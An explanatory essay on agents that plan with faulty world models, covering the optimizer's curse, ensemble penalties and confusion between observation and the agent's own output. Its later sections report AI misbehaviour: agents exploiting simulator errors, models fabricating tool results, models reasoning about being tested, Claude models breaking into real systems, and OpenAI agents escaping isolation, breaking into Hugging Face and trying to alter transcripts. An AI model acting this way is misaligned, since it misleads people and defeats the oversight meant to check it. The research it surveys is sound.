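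Some people have hoped that a powerful AI could be contained if it confused its model with the world. A commenter on *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* wonders whether an advanced AI might see no relevant difference between a detailed simulation in its own memory and the outside world, and be content to improve the simulation. People already enjoy arranging buildings in SimCity and being polite to video game characters. The post's author thinks this is possible but notes that the AI might still act in the real world to get more computing power. Another commenter doubts that the confusion would last, because the AI's model would have to be far better than any human's, yet not good enough to show it that the simulation isn't the world.

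The last objection seems the strongest. Developers improve world models to make their products more useful, and an improvement that helps a robot find a parcel may also help it discover that it is in a simulation. Confusion is also a poor safeguard because designers can't limit it to the behavior they want to prevent. If a designer leaves the memory chip out of the robot's model so that the robot won't defend its record against its owner, it won't defend the record against the thief either.

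## Planning with a model that is wrong in places

A robot whose model includes its lens, its memory chip and its owner's wishes can still lose the parcel because of one mistaken belief about doors. Every learned model contains mistakes like this. Planning makes them matter more than if the robot met them only by chance, because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and a plan can score high either because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans the robot compares, the more likely it is that the chosen plan scored highest partly because of an error.

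### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even to careful analysts. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). If three options are all worth 0 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it averages about 2.

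Now suppose a planner compares 100 plans whose true values differ. Each plan's true value $\mu$ and the error $\varepsilon$ in its estimate are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the planner sees only their sum, $V=\mu+\varepsilon$. These estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best-looking plan has an average estimate of $2.51\times1.41\approx3.5$. True values and errors have the same spread, so on average half of that estimate is error and the plan's true value is only about 1.8.

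Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew about such options beforehand. For normal distributions centred on 0, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid V]=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,V$$

where $\sigma_\mu$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the errors. Here both are 1, so the planner should halve every estimate. The winner's estimate falls from about 3.5 to about 1.8, which is what the plan is worth on average, and the bias is gone.

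Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking, though, so the planner picks the same plan with a lower estimated value. The correction can change the decision when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and an untried plan has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 1. The formula multiplies the first estimate by 0.8 and the second by 0.5, giving 1.6 and 1.5, so the planner picks the familiar plan.

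The correction depends on using the right spreads. If the true values had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the right factor would be about 0.01, and halving would remove only about half of the bias. The lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) accept that the Bayesian method removes the curse but question where the distributions would come from. They recommend satisficing, which means settling for a plan that is good enough rather than looking for the highest score. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. They fit a separate correction to each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

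Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing was one standard deviation of the estimation errors, the best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the article gave the expected disappointment as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment to 0.54 after a reader found an error in the simulation.

The correction also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large ones extremely rare. The robot's false belief about doors doesn't fit this assumption, because it produces a large error every time a plan relies on a closed door. Suppose one plan in a hundred depends on a mistake like that, and the model scores all such plans at 10 although they are worth 0 on average. The other plans are the same as before.

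| Plans compared | Average value of the chosen plan without the mistake | Chance that the search includes a false 10 | Average value of the chosen plan with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 63% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | over 99.99% | almost 0 |

The mistake makes a planner that compares a thousand plans do worse than one that compares ten, whereas more search always helps when the mistake is absent. Halving all the estimates doesn't fix this, because a plan with a false score of 10 then gets a false score of 5 and still ranks first.

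### An agent trained inside its own model

Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *World Models* (2018) with a version of the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far end of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random moves. They used the recordings to train one network that compresses each frame to 64 numbers and another that predicts the next compressed frame and whether the agent dies. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this learned version of the game and tested it in the real game.

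In early runs the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a strategy usually leads to situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

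Their remedy was noise. The model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
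| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that moved at random in the real game scored 210 ± 108, slightly better than the two agents that had nearly perfect scores in the model. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn. At higher temperatures the monsters fired again and the fireballs moved less predictably, so a trick that depended on the model's exact response stopped working reliably. At 1.30 the simulated game became so hard that the agent learned less.

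A designer who saw only the scores inside the model would have chosen the worst agent. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best noise setting because they could test agents in the real game. Noise reduces exploitation, but choosing the right amount requires testing in the real environment, which the model was meant to replace.

### Simulated robots and simulated users

Similar surprises are common in AI research. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, some of them by exploiting loopholes in their rewards. Engineers now use much larger models, including some that generate video of the predicted results of a robot's actions, and their agents find errors in these models too.

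*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, that learned to pick up a box by practicing inside a learned model. In one predicted sequence that the training rewarded, the robot moves its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleports into its grasp. In another, also rewarded, the hand stays well away from the box and pulls it closer with what the paper calls an "invisible force".

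These models also tend to predict success even when the robot's actions would fail. In an example from *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a robot has to lift a cup and empty it into a bin. Its actions fail in a conventional physics simulator, but the video model shows it lifting the cup and pouring. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls this tendency failure insensitivity. The paper tries to correct it by running altered action sequences to see how each one really ends, then training the model further on them. A likely cause of the tendency is that people mostly record robots succeeding, so the model has seen few failures.

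Language models can serve as simulators too. For example, developers training a customer-service agent often have a second language model play the customer. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared two agents trained this way, one with the simulated customer at a temperature of 0.1 and the other with it at 1.0. The first agent earned consistently higher rewards in training, and sooner, but became worse at the actual tasks, while the second did not. The paper suggests that the first agent had learned to phrase its questions in ways that reliably drew favourable replies from that simulator. This matches the pattern in the Doom experiment, which used a very different kind of model eight years earlier.

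An agent can also fail when its model predicts correctly. *GreenWAM* (2026) presents a robot system that predicts video of the future as well as choosing actions, so the researchers could compare each prediction with what happened. They reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In 19 of the 20 familiar cases, the system correctly predicted the scene, including the failure, such as a block that the gripper never releases, but went ahead anyway. In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misperceiving or mispredicting the scene, for instance by grasping the wrong object and predicting success. Training that maintained the system's video prediction raised its success rate by 8% in altered scenes and made no difference in familiar ones. Forty failures of one system are a small sample, but they suggest that an engineer should find out which kind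 of failure a robot has before spending money on a better model.

### Ensembles and penalties

A planner could avoid its model's errors if it knew where they were. One way to estimate this is to train several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point or on a different random sample of the data. Where the data are plentiful, the models learn the same thing. Where data are scarce, they guess, and their guesses tend to differ. For a situation $s$ and an action $a$, let $f_i(s,a)$ be the next situation that model $i$ predicts. The largest disagreement in the ensemble is then

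$$u(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disagreement between models measures uncertainty caused by limited data, not randomness in the world. If a courier tosses a coin each day to decide whether to come, well-trained models will all predict a 50% chance that he comes, so they agree even though the outcome is uncertain.

MOPO, a method for learning from a fixed set of recordings without any new experience, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

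$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the robot has five models. If it shuts the door and leaves, four of them predict that the parcel survives with probability 1 and the fifth predicts 0.7, so the average is 0.94 and the largest disagreement is 0.3. If it stays to guard the parcel, the average is 0.90 and the largest disagreement is 0.02. Without a penalty, the robot shuts the door and leaves. With $\lambda=0.5$, leaving scores $0.94-0.15=0.79$ and guarding scores $0.90-0.01=0.89$, so the robot stays. It also stays for any other $\lambda$ above $1/7$.

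MOPO also comes with a guarantee. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), which applies the method to recommender systems, writes it as

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ge\eta(\pi^*)-2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi^*)$$

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $\eta$ is the total reward it earns in the real world. MOPO learns the policy $\hat\pi$, the best possible policy is $\pi^*$, and $\epsilon(\pi^*)$ is the uncertainty encountered in following $\pi^*$. *MOPO* (2020) restates the result: the learned policy can do about as well as any policy that keeps to situations of low uncertainty. If guarding is the best plan and the robot has plenty of data on guarding, it loses little by being cautious. If the best plan involves situations with little data, the guarantee is much weaker.

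The proof assumes that the penalty is large enough to cover the harm that the model's errors could do. An ensemble offers no such assurance. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO in practice doesn't even measure disagreement. Each model in its ensemble predicts a standard deviation along with an average, and the penalty is the largest of these standard deviations,

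$$\hat u(s,a)=\max_i\,\lVert\sigma_i(s,a)\rVert$$

This number is high for the courier with the coin, even though the models predict his behaviour as well as anyone could, so MOPO would steer the robot away from him too. This may partly explain why, as *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes, MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the recordings include expert behaviour.

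*MOReL* (2020) draws a sharp line where MOPO applies a gradual penalty. It labels each combination of situation and action as known or unknown, in practice by checking whether the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold $c$. The reward becomes

$$r_p(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a) & \text{if } u(s,a)\le c\\ -\kappa & \text{if } u(s,a)>c\end{cases}$$

and any plan that enters the unknown region ends there, in a state that *MOReL* labels HALT. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot's door plan stops at the door and earns $-\kappa$. Under MOPO, a large enough predicted gain can still outweigh the penalty. Under MOReL with a large $\kappa$, practically nothing can.

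Researchers have since adapted both ideas to video models. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight in training to stretches of predicted video that look badly hallucinated, because they would otherwise supply false rewards. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends checking whether the model has enough data to support a prediction before a robot learns from it, but leaves open how strict the check should be. A strict threshold discards useful predictions, while a loose one admits situations the model can't predict. The survey therefore recommends reporting the fraction of predicted experience that was accepted. This seems sensible, because results from an agent that learned from 5% of its predictions are quite different evidence about the model than results from one that learned from 95%.

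### Shorter predictions

Errors also accumulate over time, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next one. If every step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a prediction of five steps is right throughout with probability $0.98^5\approx0.90$, and one of fifty steps with probability $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$. A planner can limit the damage by looking only $h$ steps ahead and using a learned estimate $\hat V$ for everything that follows:

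$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^h\,\hat V(s_h)\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each real step, the planner observes the world again and makes a new plan.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner of this kind for model exploitation on one simulated task, swinging up a two-joint pendulum. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the model's predicted rewards differed only slightly from the rewards the agent received. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning. The task is fairly simple, however, and the paper warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

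Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, measured how long the effect of a single disturbance lasts. In 200 trials with a small recurrent network, Parmar slightly altered only the first observation, in the direction that would do the most damage. After one step, the error was 2.26 times as large as in a comparable network without memory. The ratio fell to 1.01 after two steps and 0.02 after five. Over 30 steps, the disturbance changed the total reward of about −0.506 by less than 0.001. Another network had to predict without any new observations after the first. Its ratio started lower, at 0.65, but fell more slowly and was still between 0.02 and 0.08 at step 15. In a test version of DreamerV3, a widely used world model, the ratio after one step was only 0.026. The effect of one bad observation therefore faded quickly in these small tests. The same may not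 be true when a planner exploits an error, because it can return to that error at every step.

Language-model agents also benefit from short plans in some settings. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as their own world models by writing down a plan together with the state that each action should lead to. This also lets the agent notice when a prediction is wrong. For questions that required browsing the web, where results are hard to foresee, they cut the plans in the training data to at most two steps. Further training by trial and error then lengthened the average plan by 22.8%.

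Short predictions don't help when the mistake is in the first step, as it is with the robot's belief about the door. They also make the planner rely more on the learned estimate $\hat V$, whose errors it can exploit as well. If the robot looks ahead ten minutes and the thief comes at midnight, only $\hat V$ can account for the theft. Replanning only helps a system that plans while it acts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that when a policy trains inside a model, prediction errors pass into the policy, where looking again at each step won't remove them.

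### Going back to real data

The most direct remedy is to try the plan, see what happens and correct the model. If $D_k$ is the data after round $k$ and $\pi_k$ the policy that the agent learned from it, then

$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{\text{results of running }\pi_k\text{ in the real world}\}$$

and the engineers retrain the model on $D_{k+1}$ before the next round. Ha and Schmidhuber already proposed such a loop for harder tasks than theirs. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains why one round of data isn't enough. A model that never changes fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits, and each round of training changes the policy.

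The engineers of the humanoid robot used this method on the teleporting box. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded the hand closing on nothing, and trained the model on those recordings. The corrected model predicted that the box would stay where it was. The planner's tendency to exploit the model's errors was useful here because it led the engineers to the errors that mattered. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly advises decision-makers to spend their remaining effort trying to prove the best-looking option wrong.

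This works well when failure does little harm. A robot that misses an object it tries to grasp loses a few seconds, but the parcel robot would have to risk a real parcel by leaving it behind an unlocked door. Its engineers could use an empty box instead, provided that thieves are as likely to take it as a full one.

Real data can also confirm a mistake. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse agents whose possible models all leave out something true. Such an agent settles on the parameters $\theta$ that best fit the data its own policy $\pi$ produces:

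$$\Theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_a\pi(a)\,D\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

Here $Q$ gives the real consequences of action $a$, $Q_\theta$ gives the consequences the model predicts, and $D$ is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An action the agent never takes has $\pi(a)=0$, so errors about it contribute nothing.

Suppose the robot's model has a single rate of theft, whether or not the robot stands guard. Guarding uses battery and, according to the model, achieves nothing, so the robot spends every night charging. The parcel disappears on 70% of those nights. The model sets its rate at 0.7, which fits the data perfectly, and each further night confirms it. In reality, guarding would cut thefts to 10% of nights, but the robot could collect data for years without finding this out because it never guards. If its engineers made it stand guard on half the nights, the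 best single rate would be 0.4, which is badly wrong for both kinds of night, and the poor fit would show that the model was missing something.

### What a penalty leaves out

These methods reduce the harm a faulty model causes, and a robot with an ensemble and a penalty behaves in many situations as if it knew its model could be wrong. But the robot may still not represent that fact. A robot's model needs five things before the robot can treat it as a model. An ensemble supplies a rough version of the first, uncertainty about the world, but the penalty hides even that from the planner.

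In the earlier example, the penalty lowered the score for shutting the door and leaving to 0.79. The planner would have received the same number if all five models had agreed that the parcel survives there with probability 0.79. It can't tell a door it knows to be risky from one it knows little about, and the difference matters because the robot could remove its ignorance by trying the handle. Suppose that 60% of closed doors are locked, that a locked door always keeps the parcel safe and that an unlocked one always loses it. A robot that tries the handle, leaves if the door is locked and stays on guard if it isn't will keep the parcel safe with probability

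$$0.6\times1+0.4\times0.9=0.96$$

This plan is better than guarding every time, at 0.9, and much better than leaving every time, at 0.6. The robot can find it only by representing that its prediction about the door may be wrong and that trying the handle would show whether it is. The penalised planner keeps away from the door. An engineer who saw only its choices might well conclude that it believed the door was dangerous.

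Penalties can even discourage the robot from learning. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding an agent for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, so that it gathers data there. A designer could do the same with an ensemble by making $\lambda$ negative, so that disagreement attracts the robot. But the designer would then have made that choice in advance for every door in the building. With the handle calculation, the robot decides case by case, according to what the information is worth.

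An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members share. If all five models learned from a building where every closed door happened to be locked, all five predict that the parcel will survive with probability 1. Their disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$, and MOReL classes the door as known. The robot then shuts the door and goes to charge without trying the handle. Adding more models trained on the same data does not help.

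## Separating observation from the agent's own output and from simulation

More data would correct the robot's belief about doors if the data came from other buildings and the robot could distinguish it from the forecasts, plans, imagined results and reports of its own work that are also in its memory. The robot may mistake any of these for an observation, as it did with its noon log entry.

### Reading one's own actions as evidence

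Many AI systems learn to act by imitation. Engineers record an expert at work and use the recordings to train a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. (A language model is a sequence model for text.) To turn the model into an agent, the engineers have it take the action it predicts the expert would take next.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) showed that such an agent can go wrong even if it predicts the expert perfectly, when the expert has information that the agent lacks. Each of the expert's actions then reveals some of that information, while the agent's own actions reveal none of it but enter the record in the same form.

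Suppose that a machine is in one of two hidden states, A or B, with equal probability. An expert who knows the state presses the matching button 90% of the time. A model trained on recordings of the expert now has to operate the machine without knowing the state. It has no reason to prefer either button, and happens to press A. When the expert presses A, the state is A in 90% of cases, so the model's probability for A rises to 0.9, and it will probably press A again. After two presses of A, its probability is

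$$P(S=A\mid A,A)=\frac{0.5\times0.9^2}{0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.1^2}\approx0.99$$

The correct probability is still 0.5, because nobody who knew the state has touched the buttons. The same calculation would be right for someone watching the expert. The error also differs from a self-fulfilling prediction, because pressing the button does not change the state.

This error is called an auto-suggestive delusion. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. People who name an author in writing have usually looked the name up, so once the guess is in the text, the model may treat it as established and go on to defend it.

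### Treating actions as interventions

The solution is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which sets a variable by acting on it. When the expert presses a button, the state influences which one. When the model presses without knowing the state, the state has no influence on the choice, so the choice can't be evidence about it. The usual notation marks an intervention with "do":

$$P(S=A\mid \text{do}(A),\text{do}(A))=P(S=A)=0.5$$

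The model leaves out the factors of 0.9 and 0.1 for its own presses but keeps the factors for whatever it observes afterwards, so it can still learn from the effects of its actions.

The difference matters most when an action fails. Suppose that a lamp lights with probability 0.8 after a press that matches the state, and with probability 0.2 after one that doesn't. The model presses A and the lamp stays dark. If the model treats its press as an intervention, its probability for A falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If it reads the press as the expert's, it gets

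$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.69$$

It tried A, failed, and became more confident in A. Another failure would make it more confident still.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a problem with the same structure, a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert played three games of twenty rounds treating its own pulls as the expert's, and three more treating them as interventions. In the first set, it settled on the best arm in only one game. In another, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although it won only five rounds. In the second set, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three games. Six games alone would be little evidence, but the arithmetic explains the results. With these numbers, when the model treats a pull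 as the expert's, even a pull that pays nothing doubles the odds that the chosen arm is the best one, compared with any other arm.

This problem arises only when a single network predicts both what the agent will do and what will happen, and some relevant information is hidden from that network. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids it because engineers treat the agent's action as an input from outside the model. If the machine displayed its state on a dial, the presses would add no information, and both calculations would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings.

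The correction depends on knowing the direction of causation. If pressing a button set the machine's state, a press of A would be excellent evidence that the state was A, whoever had pressed it. A model can't learn that direction from a table of how often presses and states occur together.

### What feedback from the environment changes

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a sequence model so that, over many sessions, it learns that its own past actions carry no information about the hidden state. During training, the model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden state then reveals what the expert would have done. The engineers adjust the model's prediction towards the expert's choice, but the session continues from the model's own action. Recordings alone aren't enough for this, because if the model presses B where the recorded expert pressed A, the recording doesn't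 show what would have happened next.

Douglas and colleagues retrain the model without the expert, using its own attempts and their results. In the button example, the model's presses are independent of the state, so the state is A only half the times the model presses A. A model trained on those sessions learns to keep its probability for state A at 0.5.

They tested this with a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches match a code. The first ten digits of the code never change, and the last five are random in each game. The experts in the training data know the whole code. A small network trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would soon open, and it predicted the same after its own moves. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, relabelling those in which the lock stayed shut as failures. This made it better at predicting whether it had opened the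 lock. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities fell from 1.386 to 0.177. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, but the better predictions are still useful because an agent that predicts it may have failed has a reason to check.

Training a model on its own output helps only if the data also include what happened. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model trained on its own text will confirm its own delusions. The padlock games recorded whether the lock opened, but a web page naming Maxwell as the author includes no such result.

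Retraining also helps with the weakness of decision transformers, whose moves reflect what players usually do. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond, so a model that learns from them and then imitates the winners starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It should always start with a diamond, because it would then choose two more and win. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1.

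Developers already train chatbots on their own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this effect may partly explain why such training helps. But their experiments used small networks and simple games, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

### Tool results that never arrived

A language-model agent acts through tools, such as a database search. The model writes a request, and a surrounding program called the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads. Sometimes the model writes its own prediction of the result where the real result should be.

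*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one way an agent's own output can take the place of an observation. In runs that the paper classes as semantically wrong, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. The commercial models produced 469 such runs without a tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer without stopping in between. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained only what the model expected to find. The harness was partly at fault. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling interface.

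A language model's answers can also omit the fact that it has no tools. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an assistant for metal 3D printing that should get its figures from a separate predictive model. In 725 runs without working tools, none of the language model's answers mentioned that the tools were missing. A fake tool call appeared in 80.4% of the runs, and 17.5% also contained an invented result, in one case with a confidence interval. A neutral prompt stopped the fake calls, but 90% of the answers to 505 requests for the predictive model's outputs still gave numerical predictions, verdicts on defects or recommended settings.

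In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, responds when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. They asked it for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made the tool fail every time. With a prompt like those that companies use, 14.1% of 688 responses either asserted a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate was zero when the tool returned an error, but 45.3% when it reported success and returned a redacted value, which left the model to infer the failure from the content.

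Sethi and colleagues call these responses dishonest, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Their category includes passing on a garbled value as though it were the answer, which a model could do without intending to mislead.

A model may also report that it completed a task when the tool call failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests this by giving a model a failed tool call and comparing its final report with what it observed. Models that followed a structured format for reporting their evidence made substantially fewer unsupported claims, and their responses remained useful.

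These studies count false reports. The theory of auto-suggestive delusions also predicts that the agent will treat an invented figure as evidence in its later steps. One would expect to see a false report first, but it doesn't show that the agent has changed its plans.

### Taking real use for a test

An agent can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. This belief can make test results misleading, because the model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is watching, or worse if it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

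*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. A transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test.

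Accuracy here is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so a model that guessed at random would get 0.5. Accuracy ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

The models also often mistook real use for a test. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions, about 50 with each of the six as the assistant. On average, they classified these sessions as tests about half the time. The rate was 41% for sessions with Claude Opus, 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. The assistant's style therefore affects the judgment, even though style has nothing to do with whether the user was real.

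A model that can tell tests from real use fairly well may still judge any one conversation poorly. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a test, and the model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests. Then only 0.4% of the conversations it flags are tests. If the model relaxed its standards whenever it flagged a conversation, it would nearly always do so with a real user.

Li and colleagues measured whether models, when asked, can tell that they are being tested. They did not measure how often models consider this unprompted, but they cite other work on it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. These counts miss any model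 that recognises a test without mentioning it. Tests of introspection are needed to check whether a model's remarks reflect its internal state.

### Taking real systems for part of an exercise

In the opposite case, a test includes real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network, and its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

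According to Anthropic, all the models at first took the real systems for part of the exercise. They differed in what they made of signs to the contrary:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of the four.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and took the automatic responses of outside systems for scripted parts of the test.
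- An internal research model assumed for most of its run that everything it reached was simulated. It later noticed that one system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 gave two reasons for concluding that its environment was staged. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its secure connections, though they were genuine, and the computers showed the year as 2026. Its training data presumably contained little or nothing from that year. This reasoning is close to Jaynes's mind projection fallacy, because the model treated the limits of its own knowledge as evidence about the world.

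Anthropic's account relies on the reasoning the models wrote down, which may be incomplete. The company also stands to benefit from its conclusion that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But it warns against reading the three cases as a controlled comparison. The newest model behaved best, but it was in a different exercise and met different evidence. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular's own investigation was still under way when Anthropic published.

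Another incident that month had a different cause. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They scanned samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. They found strong evidence that agents often said so in their reasoning, and saw no agent that judged the break-in to be an intended part of the task.

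That finding is about permission and doesn't settle whether the agents believed Hugging Face was a real company. An agent can know that a system is off limits without having considered whether it is real. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to impossible tasks in the evaluation, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. It doesn't list a mistaken belief that the systems were simulated as a cause.

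However, the agents had read a published paper about the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so many of them looked for ways to alter the transcripts. METR believes OpenAI had no such check. The agents understood the test in the paper well enough, but wrongly assumed that the test they were in worked the same way.

### Labelling the source of each memory

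Recording where each entry came from, as vision software can do for a planner, also helps an agent avoid these errors. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol the model observed and the same symbol produced by the model as two different symbols. In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are interventions. The labels aren't enough by themselves, because the model has to learn what each kind of symbol implies. They also give it more to learn, since a history of three yes-or-no symbols can take 8 forms without labels and 64 with them.

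For the robot with the parcel, the labels might look like this:

| Entry | Source | Evidence that the parcel is there |
|---|---|---|
| On the table at noon | Camera | A sighting, if the lens was clear |
| On the table at one o'clock | Forecast from the noon sighting | Nothing beyond the noon sighting |
| On the table after the robot shuts the door | Planner's simulation | None |
| "Checked the parcel at two" | Robot's report, with no image from that time | None until the robot finds an image |

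Suppose that a sighting is wrong one time in ten and that the robot began with even odds. The noon sighting raises its probability to 0.9. If it mistakes the forecast and the report for two more independent sightings, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3+0.1^3}\approx0.999$$

When the robot labels a conclusion as its own output, it should also list the premises, so that the conclusion counts for only as much as they support. For example, the robot may work out from the couriers' timetable that one of them will take the parcel at noon. This conclusion should change the forecast even though it is the robot's own output, so the label "own output" alone would be too crude.

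An agent's past action can be evidence if the agent has forgotten its reasons for acting. Agents that run for a long time often shorten their records to save space. If the robot finds that it locked the parcel in a cupboard this morning, but has deleted the earlier images, the locked cupboard suggests that it had seen something worrying. Like the expert, its earlier self knew something that the present robot doesn't. A useful label would record what the agent knew when it acted.

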